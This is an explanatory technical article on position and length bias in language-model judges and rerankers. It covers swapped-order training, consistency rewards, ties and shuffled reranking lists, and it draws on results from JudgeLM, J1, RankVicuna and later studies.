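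## Does shuffling work for models that judge or rank text?

The options in a prompt can be whole texts. Developers use language models as judges, which pick the better of two responses to the same request, and as rerankers, which sort documents by relevance to a search. Position can sway both kinds of model, and the same remedy applies, which is to reorder the texts in training and change the label to match.

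### Two responses or twenty documents

For a judge, every part of the label that refers to a position has to move with the responses.

| Part of the training example | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | X, then Y | Y, then X |
| Scores | 8 and 5 | 5 and 8 |
| Verdict | First is better | Second is better |
| Verdict, if they are equally good | Tie | Tie |
| Explanation | "Answer 1 is more precise" | "Answer 2 is more precise" |

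Two responses can be shown in only two orders, so testing a judge on both gives its exact worst-case accuracy across orders.

A reranker's training label is a complete ranking, so if shuffling moves a passage from fourth to eleventh place in the prompt, its number in the ranking must change from 4 to 11. Twenty passages can be ordered in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) ways, and 100,000 shuffled lists cover only a negligible share of them, though that can still be enough to weaken a general preference for early passages.

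### What a position preference does to scores and rewards

Suppose a judge picks the first response on 40% of pairs whatever the texts say, and compares two equally good models. If one model's responses always come first, that model wins those 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70% in total. Randomising the order brings the expected result back to 50%, but position still decides 40% of the individual verdicts. If a developer uses those verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, many of the rewards will depend on the position of the response instead of its text.

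In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), swapping the two responses in every pair changed one 7-billion-parameter reward model's score on a test of instruction following by 46.2 points. The paper randomises the order when collecting rewards for its own training. The order of the grading criteria in the prompt can also change which of several candidates wins. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the criteria but not the responses, the top candidate changed in 21% to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge it tested.

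Newer judges still show position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of texts in both orders. It chose whichever text came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair.

Whether a judge favours the first or second option may depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries of news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Training a judge on both orders in one layout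 might therefore not protect it from position bias in another, though Zarei and colleagues did not train any judges.

### Judges trained on swapped pairs

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) ran an early test of swapping in *JudgeLM*. They fine-tuned judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters on verdicts from GPT-4. The judge writes a score for each answer in a pair, and the answer with the higher score wins. To make a swapped example, they exchanged the answers, the scores and the answer numbers in GPT-4's explanation.

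The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. The last two columns split the other pairs by the position the judge favours.

| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 3,500 examples, with swapping | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
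| 3,500 examples, explanation before scores | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |

Swapping raised consistency by 5.4 points and agreement by only 0.6. It probably also gave the judge more training examples, and Zhu and colleagues report no control with equal training. Using 10,000 different examples instead of 3,500 gave nearly the same consistency and a larger gain in agreement, but it required more verdicts from GPT-4, whereas swapped copies need no new ones. Writing the explanation first made the judge's preferences more even but did not make its verdicts much more stable.

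With 100,000 examples, Zhu and colleagues compared plain judges with judges using their full recipe, which combines swapping with training on reference answers. The full recipe raised consistency by 1.0, 2.0 and 3.4 points for the three model sizes, but lowered agreement with GPT-4 by 2.6, 1.5 and 1.0 points. The reference answers may explain part of either change.

Lower agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 85.8% of pairs. If GPT-4 picked an answer because of its position, swapping the answers in training keeps that answer labelled as the winner in both orders. The label may still be wrong, but it no longer favours a position.

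Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges that reason before giving a verdict. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better response was known. They compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The first was trained on each pair in a single random order, and the second on both orders in the same batch. The third was also trained on both orders, but it received a consistency reward only if its verdicts in both were correct.

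These are the results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 response pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Whitehouse and colleagues report for each order.

| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
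| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Showing both orders made almost no difference compared with one random order, with reported flip rates of 36.8% and 36.7%. This doesn't show that swapping is useless, because neither version used a fixed order, and even one random order per example prevents position from predicting the verdict across the training set.

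The consistency reward made verdicts more stable, lowering the flip rate to 28.7%. The share of pairs judged correctly in only one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share judged correctly in neither rose by 5.8. Average accuracy therefore fell slightly, even though this reward, unlike that of Zheng and colleagues, is never given for a wrong verdict.

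On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, showing both orders did seem to help. It lowered the flip rate from 32.9% with one random order to 27.7%, a difference of only 18 pairs. The consistency reward lowered it further, to 26.0%. In all three trained versions, accuracy still differed by 11 to 12 points between the two orders.

### Ties and separate scores

A judge can avoid order effects by scoring each response in a separate prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. Its verdicts can't change with the order of the responses, but it can give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version tied on 9.4% of the PPE pairs and chose correctly on 53.8%. The best paired judge, which saw both responses in one prompt, chose correctly in both orders on 43.9%.

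The comparison counts every tie as a failure. If a coin toss settled the ties, the separate scorer would be right on about 58.5% of pairs, almost the same as the paired judge's average of 58.3%. Scoring separately made this judge more stable but hardly more accurate on this test. Averaging the scores from 32 runs also reduces ties, but takes more computation.

Developers can also create ties by running a paired judge twice and recording a tie whenever its verdicts disagree. Zhu and colleagues criticise this as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge itself more reliable.

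Letting the judge declare a tie directly can also produce inconsistent verdicts, because it may declare one in only one of the two orders. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose and the article came first. With an "equal" option, reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. Discarding ties before counting reversals would have made this result look like an improvement.

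Zarei and colleagues got the least disagreement between the two orders by combining the "equal" option with a written analysis of the summaries on four criteria. Much of this stability came from ties, which the judges declared in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%.

### Shuffled lists for rerankers

A search system usually has a fast retriever that finds candidate passages and a slower reranker that sorts them. The retriever lists the passages it scores highest first, so position in the reranker's training data is a clue to relevance. Shuffling removes that clue, which would have helped the reranker whenever the retriever is good.

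Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023) measured this trade-off in *RankVicuna*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-3.5's rankings of 20 passages for about 100,000 searches. The training data included the passages in the retriever's order and a shuffled copy. They then had the model rerank 100 candidates in overlapping windows of 20. The table gives nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results, on a scale up to 100. BM25 retrieves passages by matching words, and SPLADE++ is a stronger neural retriever.

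| Candidates | Trained without shuffling | Trained with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, retriever's order | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| BM25, shuffled | 58.9 | 67.0 |
| SPLADE++, retriever's order | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| SPLADE++, shuffled | 58.9 | 72.7 |

Without shuffled training, the reranker lost 17.6 points when the SPLADE++ candidates arrived in random order. With it, the loss was only 1.9 points, but shuffled training also lowered the score by 1.9 points when the candidates were in the retriever's own order. The shuffled copies probably doubled the number of training lists, so longer training may have contributed, but extra training on lists in the retriever's order seems unlikely to explain such a large difference on shuffled candidates.

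Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, tested whether balanced positions work better than random ones. Their method shuffles each list of 20 passages, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, much like cyclic shifts from a random starting order, so that each passage appears in several parts of the list. The full method also gives more weight in the loss to moves between input and output positions that an existing reranker rarely makes. The scores below are nDCG@10 averaged over ten collections, nine of them out-of-domain.

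| Training | Retriever's order | Shuffled order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Balanced positions | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Balanced positions and weighted loss | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Random shuffling removed about four fifths of the loss, and balancing the positions removed the rest. Neither lowered the average score when passages were in the retriever's order. But when Qiao and colleagues moved a relevant passage through all 20 places, their full method did worse than a reranker trained with random shuffling in the first three places and better further down. The older model might still be the better choice for a system with a very good retriever.

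The 40,000 training lists come from 5,000 searches. If the version without shuffling used one list per search, it had much less training than the others, which would exaggerate the benefit of shuffling. The paper also compares against First, an existing reranker it describes as having no protection against position bias. First's scores on shuffled lists match those of the randomly shuffled version on every collection, so the version without shuffling is a safer baseline than First.

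These gains look much larger than those of Liu and colleagues, but Liu's baseline had already trained on options in random order, while the unshuffled rerankers had trained on lists with the best passages near the top. Shuffling has more position bias to correct when position predicts the answer in the original data.

A ranking can change while its nDCG score stays the same, since two different rankings can be equally good. Frohmann and colleagues measured consistency directly and found that some pairs of search results still swapped places after plain shuffling.

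### Preferences that a swap leaves in place

A longer response is still longer after a swap, so a judge that has learned to prefer length can pass every swap test.

Length and position can separately bias the same judges. When Zarei and colleagues let the summaries vary in length, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. They then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a set length, and the share fell to 57%. Judges that had to pick a winner still changed their choice on 24% to 53% of these length-controlled pairs when the summaries swapped positions.

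Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested the released JudgeLM-7B, whose training included swapping the positions of the two responses. When they rewrote pairs to make the worse response longer and the better one shorter, the judge reversed 59.1% of its originally correct verdicts, compared with 31.5% when they only swapped the positions. The judge was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses that any change could overturn. The test also didn't include a version trained without swapping, so it can't show whether swapping made the preference for length stronger or weaker.

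Reducing that preference requires training examples in which the longer response is worse. Zhou and colleagues add a misleading feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, to the worse response and train the judge to reject it. They report that this reduces the biases while largely preserving the judge's general ability. J1's prompt includes an instruction to ignore length as well as order, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not test how much that instruction helps.
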